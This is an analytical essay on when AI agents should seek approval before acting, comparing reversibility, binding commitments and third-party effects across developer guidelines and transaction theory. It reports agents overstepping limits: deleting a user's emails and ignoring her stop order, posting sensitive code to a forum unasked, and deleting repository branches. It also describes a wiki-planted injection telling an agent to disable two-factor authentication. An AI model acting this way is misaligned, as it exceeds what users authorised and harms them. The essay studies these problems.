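# Reversibility and effects on third parties: which actions should an AI agent take without asking?

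## Why is sending an email treated differently from editing a file?

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a file editor, a web browser, a mail account or a payment service, that let it act as well as write. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses nearly the same definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describing an agent as an AI system with tools for running code, calling outside services and sending messages. People give an agent a goal, often in a single vague sentence, and the agent works out the steps. It takes some steps without asking and waits for a person's approval before taking others.

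AI agents tend to ask before they send a message or buy something, but they often edit files without asking. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, can read and search a user's conversations in Apple Messages, but by default it asks the user to approve the text and recipients before it sends anything (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT Wallet shows the user the merchant, items, total and card, and pays only after the user authorises the purchase, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic mode that allows edits inside the project folder without checking them. Anthropic explains in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users can review these edits through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of a file.

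The pattern of letting agents edit files, but not send emails, without asking has exceptions. Outside that automatic mode, Claude Code by default asks before it modifies any file, and OpenAI lists both editing a spreadsheet and sending an email as sensitive steps for which a business can require permission. The pattern is therefore a tendency, and extending it to a new kind of action requires knowing the reason behind it.

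### How a tool call works

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it emits a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. A call to a mail tool, for instance, includes a recipient, a subject line and a body. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then runs again with that result in view, and may emit another call. The loop usually ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call. Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The software that carries out the request usually belongs to the developer who built the agent, but Anthropic's servers handle a few tools, such as web search.

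Sending an email and writing a file both start as a few lines of structured text from the model, which a program then executes. Anthropic lists both as things a model can describe but only a tool can perform. Any reason to treat them differently must lie in what happens after the program executes the text.

The loop also leaves a gap between request and execution where a check can go. The software can hold the request and show it to a person. The model can also ask a question instead of emitting the request, but this works only as long as the model keeps to its instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same set-up had worked for weeks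 on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, the rule about waiting apparently dropped out of the model's working memory, and the agent started deleting emails. It continued after she sent a message from her phone telling it to stop, and she had to run to the computer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws the lesson that an instruction in plain language is not necessarily an enforced limit.

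### Principals, third parties and scope

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and takes instructions from. The term comes from the law of agency. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the user of an AI agent, who authorises the agent to act within a defined scope that the agent should not exceed. A third party is anyone, other than the agent and its principal, whom an action affects, such as the shop assistant who has to answer a complaint or a colleague who relies on a shared folder.

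A side effect is a change in the world beyond the agent's own reasoning and notes. Intended changes count, so an email that the principal wanted to send is a side effect. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists examples that include buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files, making a web request that contains sensitive data, widening access to a system and passing a task to a second agent. OpenAI adds that even generating text may count, since it can use up the user's time and money. Under this definition, nearly everything an agent does has side effects, so an agent cannot use their presence alone to decide when to stop and ask.

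A further rule has to separate routine actions, which the agent may take without asking, from consequential ones, which need specific approval or some other precaution. The usual precaution is confirmation, in which the agent describes the action and waits for the principal to approve it.

Principals can also give approval in advance. An agent's scope of autonomy consists of the goals, tools, spending and side effects that a principal has already approved. OpenAI added this idea to the Model Spec in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) compares it to the scope of work that a consultant agrees with a client. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London through a saved account, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf. The agent first lists the travel dates, three hotel nights, airport transfers, a total budget of $4,000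 and a 24-hour limit for completing everything. If the user agrees, the agent can make the purchases without asking again before each one.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues count an action outside the authorized scope as a failure even when it causes no harm. SmarterArticles describes one of the real cases behind their tests, in which an agent was trying to diagnose a programming error. The user had allowed it to consult a developer forum but had said nothing about posting. The agent posted a reply there under the user's account and published sensitive code in the process.

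If the user had said "ask about it on the forum", posting would have been in scope, though including the sensitive code might still have been a mistake. The harder cases are actions that an instruction neither names nor rules out. For these, the agent has to decide based on some property of the action itself.

### A faulty laptop

Suppose a person with a faulty new laptop tells an agent, "Deal with this laptop, please." The agent has access to the person's files, mail, browser and saved payment card. It then does seven things.

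1. It reads the receipt.
2. It edits a local notes file, adding the purchase date and a description of the fault.
3. It drafts a complaint to the shop.
4. It sends the complaint.
5. It orders a refundable replacement.
6. It posts a public review of the shop.
7. It deletes old emails about the purchase.

The instruction names none of these actions. Most people would probably find it tiresome to approve the first three but would want to hear about the last four before they happened. Yan's experiment offers some support for that guess. Yan asked people without a software background to set standing rules for an agent in four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The last four laptop actions all involve spending,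 sending or deleting. But even the first step might involve reading private information, such as a receipt in a mailbox, so people could want to approve that too.

### Three explanations, and why the email cannot choose between them

What might the last four actions have in common that the first three lack? There are three candidates.

- **Reversibility.** The agent should ask because nobody can fully restore the earlier state once the action has happened.
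- **Binding.** The agent should ask because the action creates an obligation, or a commitment others may rely on, in the principal's name.
- **Third-party reach.** The agent should ask because the action contacts, exposes or burdens people who never agreed to it, or changes something they use.

Sending the complaint fits all of them. The agent cannot take the message back once the shop has read it. If the text offers to accept a partial refund, the shop may hold the sender to the offer. And an employee who did not ask to hear from an agent now has to deal with it. The edit to the notes file has none of these properties, provided that an earlier version survives and nobody else uses the file. Because the two actions differ in several ways at once, comparing them cannot show which difference matters. The forum post cannot show this either, since it was public, went out under the user's name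 and revealed code that could not be made secret again by deleting the post.

When OpenAI defines a tool, it warns that some tool calls have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and its two examples are sending an email and deleting a file. Anthropic likewise uses an email to a customer to illustrate an irreversible action. A sent email is hard to take back, but that does not establish that this is why an agent should ask before sending one. The email could need approval chiefly because of what it commits the sender to or whom it bothers.

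Suppose the agent writes to the shop only to ask about its opening hours. That message is as permanent as the complaint and reaches the same employee, but it commits the principal to nothing. Anyone who would let the agent send it freely but require approval for the complaint is relying on something other than permanence. File edits can be permanent too. In *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), Anthropic imagines a user who asks an agent to "organize my files". The agent deletes what it takes to be duplicates and rearranges the folders. If one of the deleted files was the only copy, the loss is permanent, even though no message has left the computer and nobody else is involved.

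An agent would act differently in cases like these depending on which explanation its rules follow. A rule based on reversibility would stop the agent from erasing the only copy of a private file without asking, but a rule based only on effects on third parties would allow it.

### The cost of asking, and of not asking

An agent that asked about every step would be safe but nearly useless. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied 163,487 posts from Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents. They paraphrase one user who supervises most of the agent's actions and finds that this takes several times longer than doing the job alone. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and suggests that one reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

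Asking for confirmation frequently may also make it a weaker safeguard. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. Yan's experiment is better evidence because the right answers were known. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. In the group that set standing rules, 148 of these excessive actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when the agent asked.

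An agent that never asks before acting leaves its principal to find mistakes afterwards. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, or parallel lines of work, from a remote code repository; in another, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. Controlled tests suggest that overstepping is common in situations that encourage it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues recreated such situations in 286 tasks based on real cases and ran four leading models through them. According to SmarterArticles, they recorded at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. Because the tasks recreate these situations, the figure is not an estimate for everyday use. *DelegationBench* (2026), a related set of tests, notes that agents in the Zhang study that asked the user first overstepped less often.

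Users also complain about this outside the laboratory. Mittal and colleagues collected Reddit posts about agent failures, including cases where agents went beyond the request or took consequential actions without approval. We cannot tell from these posts how often this happens, because people are more likely to write about unusual or frustrating experiences.

Many experienced users watch the agent work instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching works well for a long series of file edits, because the user can stop the agent halfway and fix its mistakes. It doesn't work for an email, because the recipient already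 has the message by the time the user sees it.

If agents could pick out the few actions that call for a pause, asking first might not burden users much. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, about one in 125. However, Claude did the classifying, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times before it contacts anyone. An agent that handles someone's correspondence and shopping would reach irreversible actions much sooner, as the agent in the laptop example does at its fourth step.

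## Where do developers' written rules draw the line?

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave, including when an agent should stop and ask. They and Google also publish more practical material, such as sample instructions for programmers and descriptions of when a product pauses for approval. Reversibility appears in nearly all of these texts, and third parties appear in most, sometimes in a single word. Actions that bind the principal get little attention except in instructions for agents that operate a web browser, which can accept a contract with one click.

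### An unwanted plane ticket

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI imagine a user who wants help with a Japanese cheesecake and an assistant that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. They propose that users should have to personally approve some decisions, such as large, irreversible financial transactions. They also suggest that when a user has expressed no preference, an agent could assume that people would rather not have their money spent, and could choose the least disruptive way to reach the goal.

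The transaction in the example is both large and permanent, so the example doesn't settle whether an agent should ask before making a small payment that nobody can recover, or a large one that the seller would refund. Later documents often leave this unclear too.

### Scope in OpenAI's Model Spec

Two neighbouring sections of the October 2025 Model Spec covered what an agent may do on its own. Both had "root" authority, the highest level, which neither developers nor users can override.

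OpenAI wants an agent's scope of autonomy to specify what it may do and when it must pause. The agent must ask before going beyond that scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI suggests storing the scope as a record that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline, the maximum cost and any limits on particular tools, plus a free-text field. Every scope also needs a time at which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

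The suggested record has a field for cost but none for whether an action is permanent or affects other people. A user who cares about either would have to write it into the tool limits or the free text.

Once a scope exists, the three properties matter much less. On the London trip, each booking commits the traveller to an airline and may not be refundable, but the agent needs no further approval for it. The user had already told the agent to book everything. OpenAI still has the agent check its plan with the user first, presumably because the request didn't set a budget or say whether the flights should be non-stop. Those details would be missing even if every ticket were refundable.

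OpenAI also prohibits some high-risk activities unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises them. Its examples are hacking, deception, acquiring resources, starting sub-agents and self-modification. Starting a sub-agent to search for hotels can be easy to undo, commits the user to nothing and may affect nobody else. OpenAI seems concerned here with keeping control of the agent, which is a separate issue from reversibility, commitments and effects on third parties.

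### Side effects in the Model Spec

The neighbouring section, "Control and communicate side effects", applies within the scope the user has agreed to. OpenAI tells the model to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to keep its actions in proportion to the goal. The model should avoid bad surprises, which OpenAI defines as unexpected, lasting harm that the user may not have meant to allow. It should also prefer approaches that disrupt the user and "non-users" as little as possible and, where possible, are easy to reverse.

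OpenAI's section therefore focuses mostly on reversibility. Its only direct reference to third parties is "non-users", and OpenAI doesn't explain how much disruption to them should count. It also gives no principle for actions that commit the user to something, although its list of side effects starts with ticket purchases.

The other actions on that list vary in how easily they can be undone and whether they affect third parties. Deleting a file from the user's own computer may be permanent but affect no one else. An edit to an external document is often easy to undo, but other people may already have relied on the new text. Widening access to a system is quick to reverse, although someone may have copied data in the meantime. Sending sensitive data in a web request can expose the user permanently and involve no third party except the recipient. OpenAI lists these actions together and doesn't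 say which feature led it to include each one.

OpenAI prefers changes that the agent can reverse itself to changes that the user would have to reverse. Suppose an agent archives 400 messages by mistake. If it can move them all back, the user only has to tell it to. Unsubscribing the user from 40 newsletters can be reversed too, but if each one requires a new sign-up through a link in a confirmation email, the user could spend an afternoon doing it.

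The Spec includes other precautions besides asking. OpenAI suggests that the agent back up the current state or do a trial run before an irreversible step. The agent should also document what it has done, explain how to reverse or mitigate it, and make its work easy for authorised people to follow. These measures work better for files than for messages, because a backup can restore a deleted file but can't remove a sent email from the recipient's inbox.

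In one of OpenAI's worked examples, whether the agent should ask first depends almost entirely on reversibility. A user asks the agent to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and to delete promotional emails from the last six months. The user has explicitly requested both actions, but OpenAI still counts it as a violation if the agent starts without asking. In the approved response, the agent points out that both steps could be hard to undo after a mistake. It offers to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. Neither step commits the user to anything, and OpenAI doesn't mention the companies that send the emails. The request is difficult because the agent has to interpret "newsletters I don't read", and bulk deletion would make any misinterpretation permanent.

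### A message to a peer

Reversibility doesn't explain every rule in the Spec. In one of its examples, a user is going through a difficult situation with a peer. The agent may offer advice and suggest ways to approach the peer, but "in no circumstances" should it message the peer on its own to resolve the issue. OpenAI makes no exception for a harmless message or one the agent could retract, so this rule is stricter than anything in the Spec about deleting files.

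OpenAI's stated reason for the ban is that an agent should never pursue goals that the instructions don't state or logically require. The ban also protects the peer from an unexpected intervention and the user from having the agent speak for them without permission, but OpenAI cites neither benefit. If the user says, "Message Sam and sort this out," the agent has been given the goal, so OpenAI's reason no longer applies, even though Sam hasn't agreed to anything. The rule is therefore about the agent's authority, although the example looks like one about third parties.

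Doubt about an instruction is another reason to ask. OpenAI wants the agent to seek confirmation before any potentially harmful action if, for example, the user seems to have left out a "not" or may have pasted in malicious text without reading it. In one example, a user tells the agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. An administrator could reverse both changes later, but the agent should still ask first because the user may not have meant to endorse those instructions.

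OpenAI says that when the user's goals are unclear, the agent should minimise the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding, which is close to a formula. The expected irreversible cost is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the agent has misunderstood and *L* is the loss that would remain after everyone had undone what they could. A 2% chance of wrongly buying a non-refundable $500 ticket has an expected cost of $10, the same as a 20% chance of wrongly buying a non-refundable $50 ticket.

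On this reading, an agent doesn't always need to ask before taking an irreversible action. It could delete a file without asking if the user had pointed to that exact file, since *p* would be close to zero. It should be more careful if told to "delete the duplicates". However, the formula doesn't specify whose losses count, and an agent that counted only the user's would reach different answers from one that also counted a stranger's.

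### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI has since revised the Spec twice. In December 2025, it added principles for users under 18, according to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). It made a larger revision on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the revised document as organised around underlying values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI explains there that models now take more consequential actions and need judgement for situations their instructions don't address.

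The most important change for agents may be that OpenAI moved the section "Control and communicate side effects" from root to user-level authority, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this change from OpenAI's changelog in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which compares the two versions. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no functional difference given what users could already do.

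That is probably right for the user's own files and money. Under the old version, a user could already accept side effects by agreeing to a scope. The case of third parties is less clear, because the section that lost its root status also required the model to limit disruption to non-users. People can reasonably waive protection for their own inbox, but it's harder to see why they should be able to waive it for someone else's. Other rules still limit what a user can authorise. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version requires models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and to attend to the circumstances of "those affected". These duties are broad enough that an agent could try to satisfy them by making an email more polite instead of asking whether to send it.

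One instruction that kept its root status requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that OpenAI refers only to *side* effects, when an action's direct effects should count too. The wording is less odd if OpenAI still uses the term as it did in 2025, when its examples of side effects included tickets and emails that the user wanted. Mowshowitz also notes a new warning against getting round a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to email a customer shouldn't ask another agent to do it.

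The new version also discusses a user who wants to send an angry email. OpenAI says the model can point out that the user might regret it on reflection, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. The user has clearly authorized the email, and the model speaks up so that the user can reconsider. The reason could be that the email is permanent, might damage a relationship, or would upset the recipient.

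Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is a clear example, because several good reasons all favor caution.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies more openly on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, distinguishes Claude's principals, who include users and the businesses that build on Claude, from third parties. Claude doesn't take instructions from third parties, such as the employee who receives the laptop complaint, but it should still weigh their interests.

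When an action might cause harm, Claude should consider several factors separately, including how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether they had consented to the risk, and whether Claude would cause the harm directly or only contribute to it from a distance. These factors include reversibility explicitly and divide third-party reach into the number of people affected and their consent. None corresponds neatly to the third property, binding, although a bad contract would presumably count as a harm to the person who has to honour it.

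The factors can conflict. An agent that reorganises a shared calendar might inconvenience 30 people for an hour, while one that deletes a user's only copy of a photograph harms one person permanently. Anthropic gives no rule for weighing the number of people affected against the permanence of the harm. The factors are also meant to help Claude decide whether to act at all, which isn't quite the same as whether to ask. A user's approval might be enough to justify deleting the photograph, but the user can't consent on behalf of 30 colleagues.

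Askell and Carlsmith hold Claude to a higher standard for things it does without instruction. They compare it to a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments on their own initiative than for doing so because the client insisted. OpenAI's ban on messaging a peer rests on a similar idea but is absolute, whereas Anthropic applies a stricter standard to uninstructed actions without forbidding them.

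Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when an agent is working alone. Waiting for a person is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid unnecessary waiting, for example by making choices that people can see and reverse while it keeps working.

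Askell and Carlsmith write that excessive caution has real downsides and that an unhelpful response is never "trivially" safe. On that view, an agent that checks in needlessly is making a mistake.

Anthropic also says that firm rules make most sense when errors are severe enough to make predictability critical, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. At least some irreversible actions seem to meet all three conditions. For example, an agent that reads a stranger's web page before making a payment can make an expensive mistake, and the stranger has a motive to cause one. So Anthropic's reasoning supports a fixed rule for a few actions, even if judgement is better for the rest.

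### Sample instructions for programmers

Anthropic comes closer to such a rule in its prompting guide for the Claude 4.6 models, published in early 2026. It warns developers that, without guidance, the model may take actions that are hard to reverse or that affect shared systems. It offers a sample instruction under which the agent may freely take local, reversible actions, such as editing files and running tests, but should ask before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people.

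Destructive operations include deleting files and dropping database tables. Hard-to-reverse operations include a forced push, which overwrites the history of a shared code repository. Operations visible to others include posting a comment, sending a message and uploading code where colleagues will see it.

Anthropic puts operations visible to other people in a separate category and has the agent ask before doing them, even if they can be reversed. A programmer can delete a comment, or reverse an ordinary code upload by uploading a correction, so an agent that considered only reversibility might post comments and upload code without asking. This is the clearest statement in any of the texts that reaching other people can be enough reason to ask.

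Anthropic's sample joins the conditions with "or", so any one of them is enough to trigger a question. An agent following it never has to decide whether permanence matters more than visibility, but it asks more questions, including some about trivial things, such as a one-line comment to a colleague who comments on the same document all day. The conditions don't include whether an action is binding, perhaps because programmers seldom make contracts through a code editor.

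### Where products stop

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that clicks and types on websites. According to its system card, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI trained Operator to ask before finalising actions that affect the state of the world, such as placing an order or sending an email. ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator that July, also asks permission before taking actions with real consequences, such as purchases.

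OpenAI also made both products refuse some high-stakes financial tasks, such as bank transfers, and required the user to keep watching during some sensitive work, including email. A transfer is hard to reverse and moves the user's own money, so it is the sort of action a user could be asked to approve. But OpenAI evidently thought that a confirmation might not be enough protection. An agent that has been tricked can describe a fraudulent payment in a way that looks reasonable to the person approving it.

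"Affecting the state of the world" is also much too broad to be a rule on its own, because even putting an item in an online shopping basket affects the state of a shop's computer. The examples narrow it to steps such as buying and sending, but leave unclear what those steps have in common.

OpenAI's newer agents leave more of the choice to the user. In September 2026, the company launched "dots", agents that keep working in the background when nobody is giving them instructions. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what their dots can do on their own. The safeguards include custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts.

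Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, reports that a dot working unprompted uses read-only tools to read the user's connected apps. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice by itself but sent it only after he approved. The draft was private and easy to discard, while sending it meant asking another organisation for money in his name. He could have cancelled the invoice afterwards, so reversibility is a weaker reason for waiting for his approval than the effect on another organisation or the use of his name.

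Google's 2025 documentation for its Gemini computer-use model, which operates a browser, is more explicit about binding actions. It includes a sample instruction telling the agent to fill in the form or write the message first, then ask for confirmation before the final, irreversible step, such as clicking "Send" or "Confirm Purchase". The user can then check the actual text or total instead of approving a vague plan.

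Google's sample rules cover purchases, messages, social media posts, sensitive personal information and logging in to accounts. They also require the agent to ask before it accepts terms of service, a privacy policy or even a cookie notice. Most people could withdraw their consent to cookies in under a minute without affecting anyone else, but cookie notices are included because clicking one expresses agreement, which Google leaves to the user. Anthropic's documentation for computer use also advises developers to have a person confirm tasks that require affirmative consent, such as accepting cookies, making financial transactions and agreeing to terms of service.

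These cookie notices are better evidence about binding than an email or a purchase, because the other two properties are nearly absent. They also show that a rule based on binding can make an agent ask often. A user who sends an agent to compare prices on 20 websites could face 20 questions about cookies, although Google allows developers to adapt the sample.

### When the properties conflict

Few of these texts cover cases where one property favours asking and another does not. OpenAI deliberately leaves this open. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the company's guidance on side effects a "decision rubric" and says that such rubrics work "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". The agent has to balance reversibility, proportion and the risk of bad surprises against other aims, such as finishing the task quickly.

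Under the 2025 Spec's one tiebreaker, the model should default to inaction if two root-level principles conflict. This couldn't rank permanence against disruption to non-users, because both were considerations within a single principle. That principle has since moved to user level, so a rule for root-level conflicts wouldn't cover it anyway.

OpenAI compares its approach to case law, where rulings on particular cases fill gaps in a written constitution. It says it keeps the number of examples small and often chooses hard ones near an important boundary. Such examples could teach a model a great deal without ranking the properties, but only if each one isolated a single property, and the example of sending an email doesn't. The inbox example comes much closer because it is nearly all about reversibility. OpenAI has no matching example of an easily reversed action that the agent should hold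 back from solely because of its effect on a stranger.

The lists used in products avoid the problem more crudely. An agent that must ask before every purchase doesn't need to know whether the reason is the money, the contract or the difficulty of getting a refund. But when an action isn't on the list, such as cancelling someone else's restaurant reservation or joining a waiting list with limited places, the agent has to work out what the listed actions have in common, and the texts support different answers.

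| Text | Reversibility | Binding | Third-party reach | How the properties combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues (2023) | Approval for large, irreversible transactions | Spending only | Prefer the least disruptive action | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Named repeatedly; undoing by the agent preferred | Purchases listed, no principle | "Non-users", mentioned once in the side-effects section | Balance the considerations |
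| Askell and Carlsmith | A factor in the severity of harm | Not named | Number of people affected, and their consent | Overall judgement |
| Anthropic's prompting guide, early 2026 | Destructive or hard-to-reverse operations | Not named | Operations visible to others | Any one is enough |
| Anthropic's computer-use documentation | Not named in the advice on confirmation | Terms, cookies and payments | Not named in the advice on confirmation | Ask before consequential actions or those needing consent |
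| Operator and ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Not part of the general rule for asking | Purchases | Emails | Examples only |
| Google's Gemini documentation, 2025 | Stop before the final, irreversible step | Agreements have their own category | Messages and public posts | Any listed action is enough |

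## When can an action really be undone?

Whether an action can be undone depends on how it was done, who tries to undo it, and when. Developers' rules tend to treat reversibility as a fixed feature of an action instead, as if deleting an email were always permanent and editing a file never were. In the last step of the laptop example, suppose the mail service keeps deleted messages in a bin for 30 days. If the agent deletes the old emails about the purchase, their owner can restore them within that time but not later. An assistant who may delete mail but not open the bin can't restore them at all, and nobody can if the agent used a command that skips the bin.

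Whether an action can be undone depends on who has the authority to restore the earlier state, how they can do it and how long they have. A rule that lets agents take "reversible" actions without asking has to specify all three for each action it covers.

### Real actions in database theory

Database designers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. Their basic unit is the transaction, a group of changes that must either all take effect or have no effect. For example, moving $100 between two accounts takes two changes, and the money must not disappear if the computer crashes between them.

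*The Transaction Concept* (1981), by the database researcher Jim Gray, distinguishes three kinds of action within a transaction. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need undoing. The system can and must undo protected actions, such as changing a database record, if the transaction fails. Real actions are permanent once they happen. Gray's examples are operating a cash dispenser and moving an aeroplane's wings.

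The system makes a protected action reversible by writing the old and new values to a log. If the transaction fails, the system works backwards through the log and restores the old values. Gray compares the log to the thread that Theseus followed out of the Labyrinth. Restoring the logged values doesn't undo any other effects the transaction had.

Besides keeping the log, the system has to hide a transaction's changes from other transactions until the transaction commits, or becomes final. Otherwise, a second transaction might read a change and use it. Undoing the first would then mean undoing the second too, which might already be final. So even inside a single database, undoing a change reliably depends on no other transaction having used it.

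Gray recommends delaying real actions until the transaction commits. A cash machine, for example, should release the notes only after everything else has succeeded. Google's advice for browser agents is similar, except that the agent should fill in a form and then wait for a person's approval before the last click.

Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues (*AtomicFaaS*, 2026) tested this idea on a cloud program that books a trip through several outside services, takes a payment and sends a confirmation email. They made one service fail at a time, either by having it refuse the request or by shutting down the program mid-call. A version with hand-written cancellation steps cleaned up after a refusal but couldn't recall the email. When the program shut down, this version cancelled nothing, because the cancellation steps were part of the program. The researchers' system kept its records outside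 the program and held the email until the other steps had succeeded. It left no effects behind after any of the failures, although all the outside services were mock-ups.

An agent can delay an email only if the rest of the task doesn't depend on the reply. It can hold a confirmation until the end, but it has to ask a hotel whether a room is available before it can continue.

### Compensation and what it leaves behind

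Delay also fails when a task involves several organisations, each of which makes its own part final. Gray describes a human travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer who then cancels. The travel agent can't restore the old values in the airline's records, so they have to counteract the booking with a new transaction, a cancellation. Gray calls this a compensating transaction, and suggests that if all else fails it might just be a message asking a person for help.

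In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem turned compensation into a general method called a saga. Heisterberg and colleagues describe a saga as splitting a long transaction into steps and pairing each one with a compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. For the trip, the system might release the car, cancel the hotel and then refund the flight.

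Compensation is weaker than restoring old values from a log. Other people can see the effects until the compensation runs, and some effects have no compensation. Even when it works, it only roughly restores the earlier state. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) adds that compensation is a separate operation, which needs its own permissions and can fail. The hotel's cancellation page might be down, for example.

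Some newer systems use a language model to work out the compensating steps, which adds another way to fail. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises one of them, SagaLLM, for relying on a model to find the inputs for those steps, because the model may invent inputs. An agent could then try to undo a mistaken booking but cancel a different one.

Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, distinguish rollback, which removes all trace of an action and its reversal, from compensation, which leaves a record of both. If a bank sends money out of an account and then returns it, the balance may be the same as before, but the account still has a record of both transfers.

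The two extra lines on the statement are a residue, the effects that remain after someone has undone an action or compensated for it. A residue can be trivial, like those lines, or costly, like a cancellation fee. People can reasonably disagree about whether a refund makes up for a purchase.

Colombo and Pace also describe several ways of losing the ability to roll back. One is contact with an outside party. For example, a bookshop can undo an order on its own computers only until it books a delivery with a shipping company. Others are deliberately discarding old copies because they are expensive to keep, and accidentally damaging the recovery data.

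An action can become permanent long after it happened, even if nobody touches the result. If an agent edits a file on Monday and a clean-up program deletes the old backups on Friday, the user has four days to restore the original. An agent that relies on a backup should know when it will expire. A user who reviews the agent's work once a month needs backups that last longer than one who checks every evening.

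### Four classes of agent action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task. It separates an agent's context and beliefs from the state of the outside world. Software can always roll back the context by cutting off its later part, but whether anyone can roll back the state of the outside world depends on what the agent has done.

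They sort actions into four classes by their effect on *W*. In their notation, exec(*a*) is the effect of carrying out action *a*, the symbol ∘ means that the effect on its left follows the one on its right, and id means no change.

- **Idempotent:** exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), and *W* doesn't change. Reading a file is an example.
- **Reversible:** there is an action *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id. An agent can create a file and then delete it.
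- **Compensable:** there is no exact inverse, but a further action comp(*a*) leaves *W* in a state that is acceptable under the user's new instructions. An agent can cancel a ticket and pay the fee.
- **Irreversible:** there is no compensation, or its cost is prohibitive. Examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The formula for idempotent actions covers more actions than the description beside it. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, so deletion fits the formula even if it destroys the only copy. This class is safe because of the condition that *W* doesn't change.

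Zhai and colleagues show what happens when a user's new instructions conflict with something the agent has already done. An idempotent action takes no work to undo, and a reversible one takes only its inverse. A compensable action always involves some loss, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to follow the new instructions fully. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, but in practice it means that better planning can't remove the work or loss once the agent has acted. Developers can reduce both in advance by changing the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function, or by moving irreversible steps to the end of the task.

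The paper also defines a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible. If each of the seven laptop actions has its own tool, the ratio is 3/7, because reading the receipt, editing the notes and drafting the complaint count. If the mailbox is set to move deleted emails to a bin that the agent can open, the ratio rises to 4/7, even though the agent and its instructions are the same.

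Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, but Heisterberg and colleagues say that nothing can compensate for it. Each view fits some emails. A correction can repair a message that gave the wrong time for a meeting, but it can't make the recipient forget a confidential attachment. The right class depends on what the email contained and what the sender would accept as a repair, so an agent can't determine it from the name of the tool.

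*Task-State Governance* (2026) likewise treats a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification, but its designers worry that an "undo" button could mislead people. Their rollback screen shows which steps the software would restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically.

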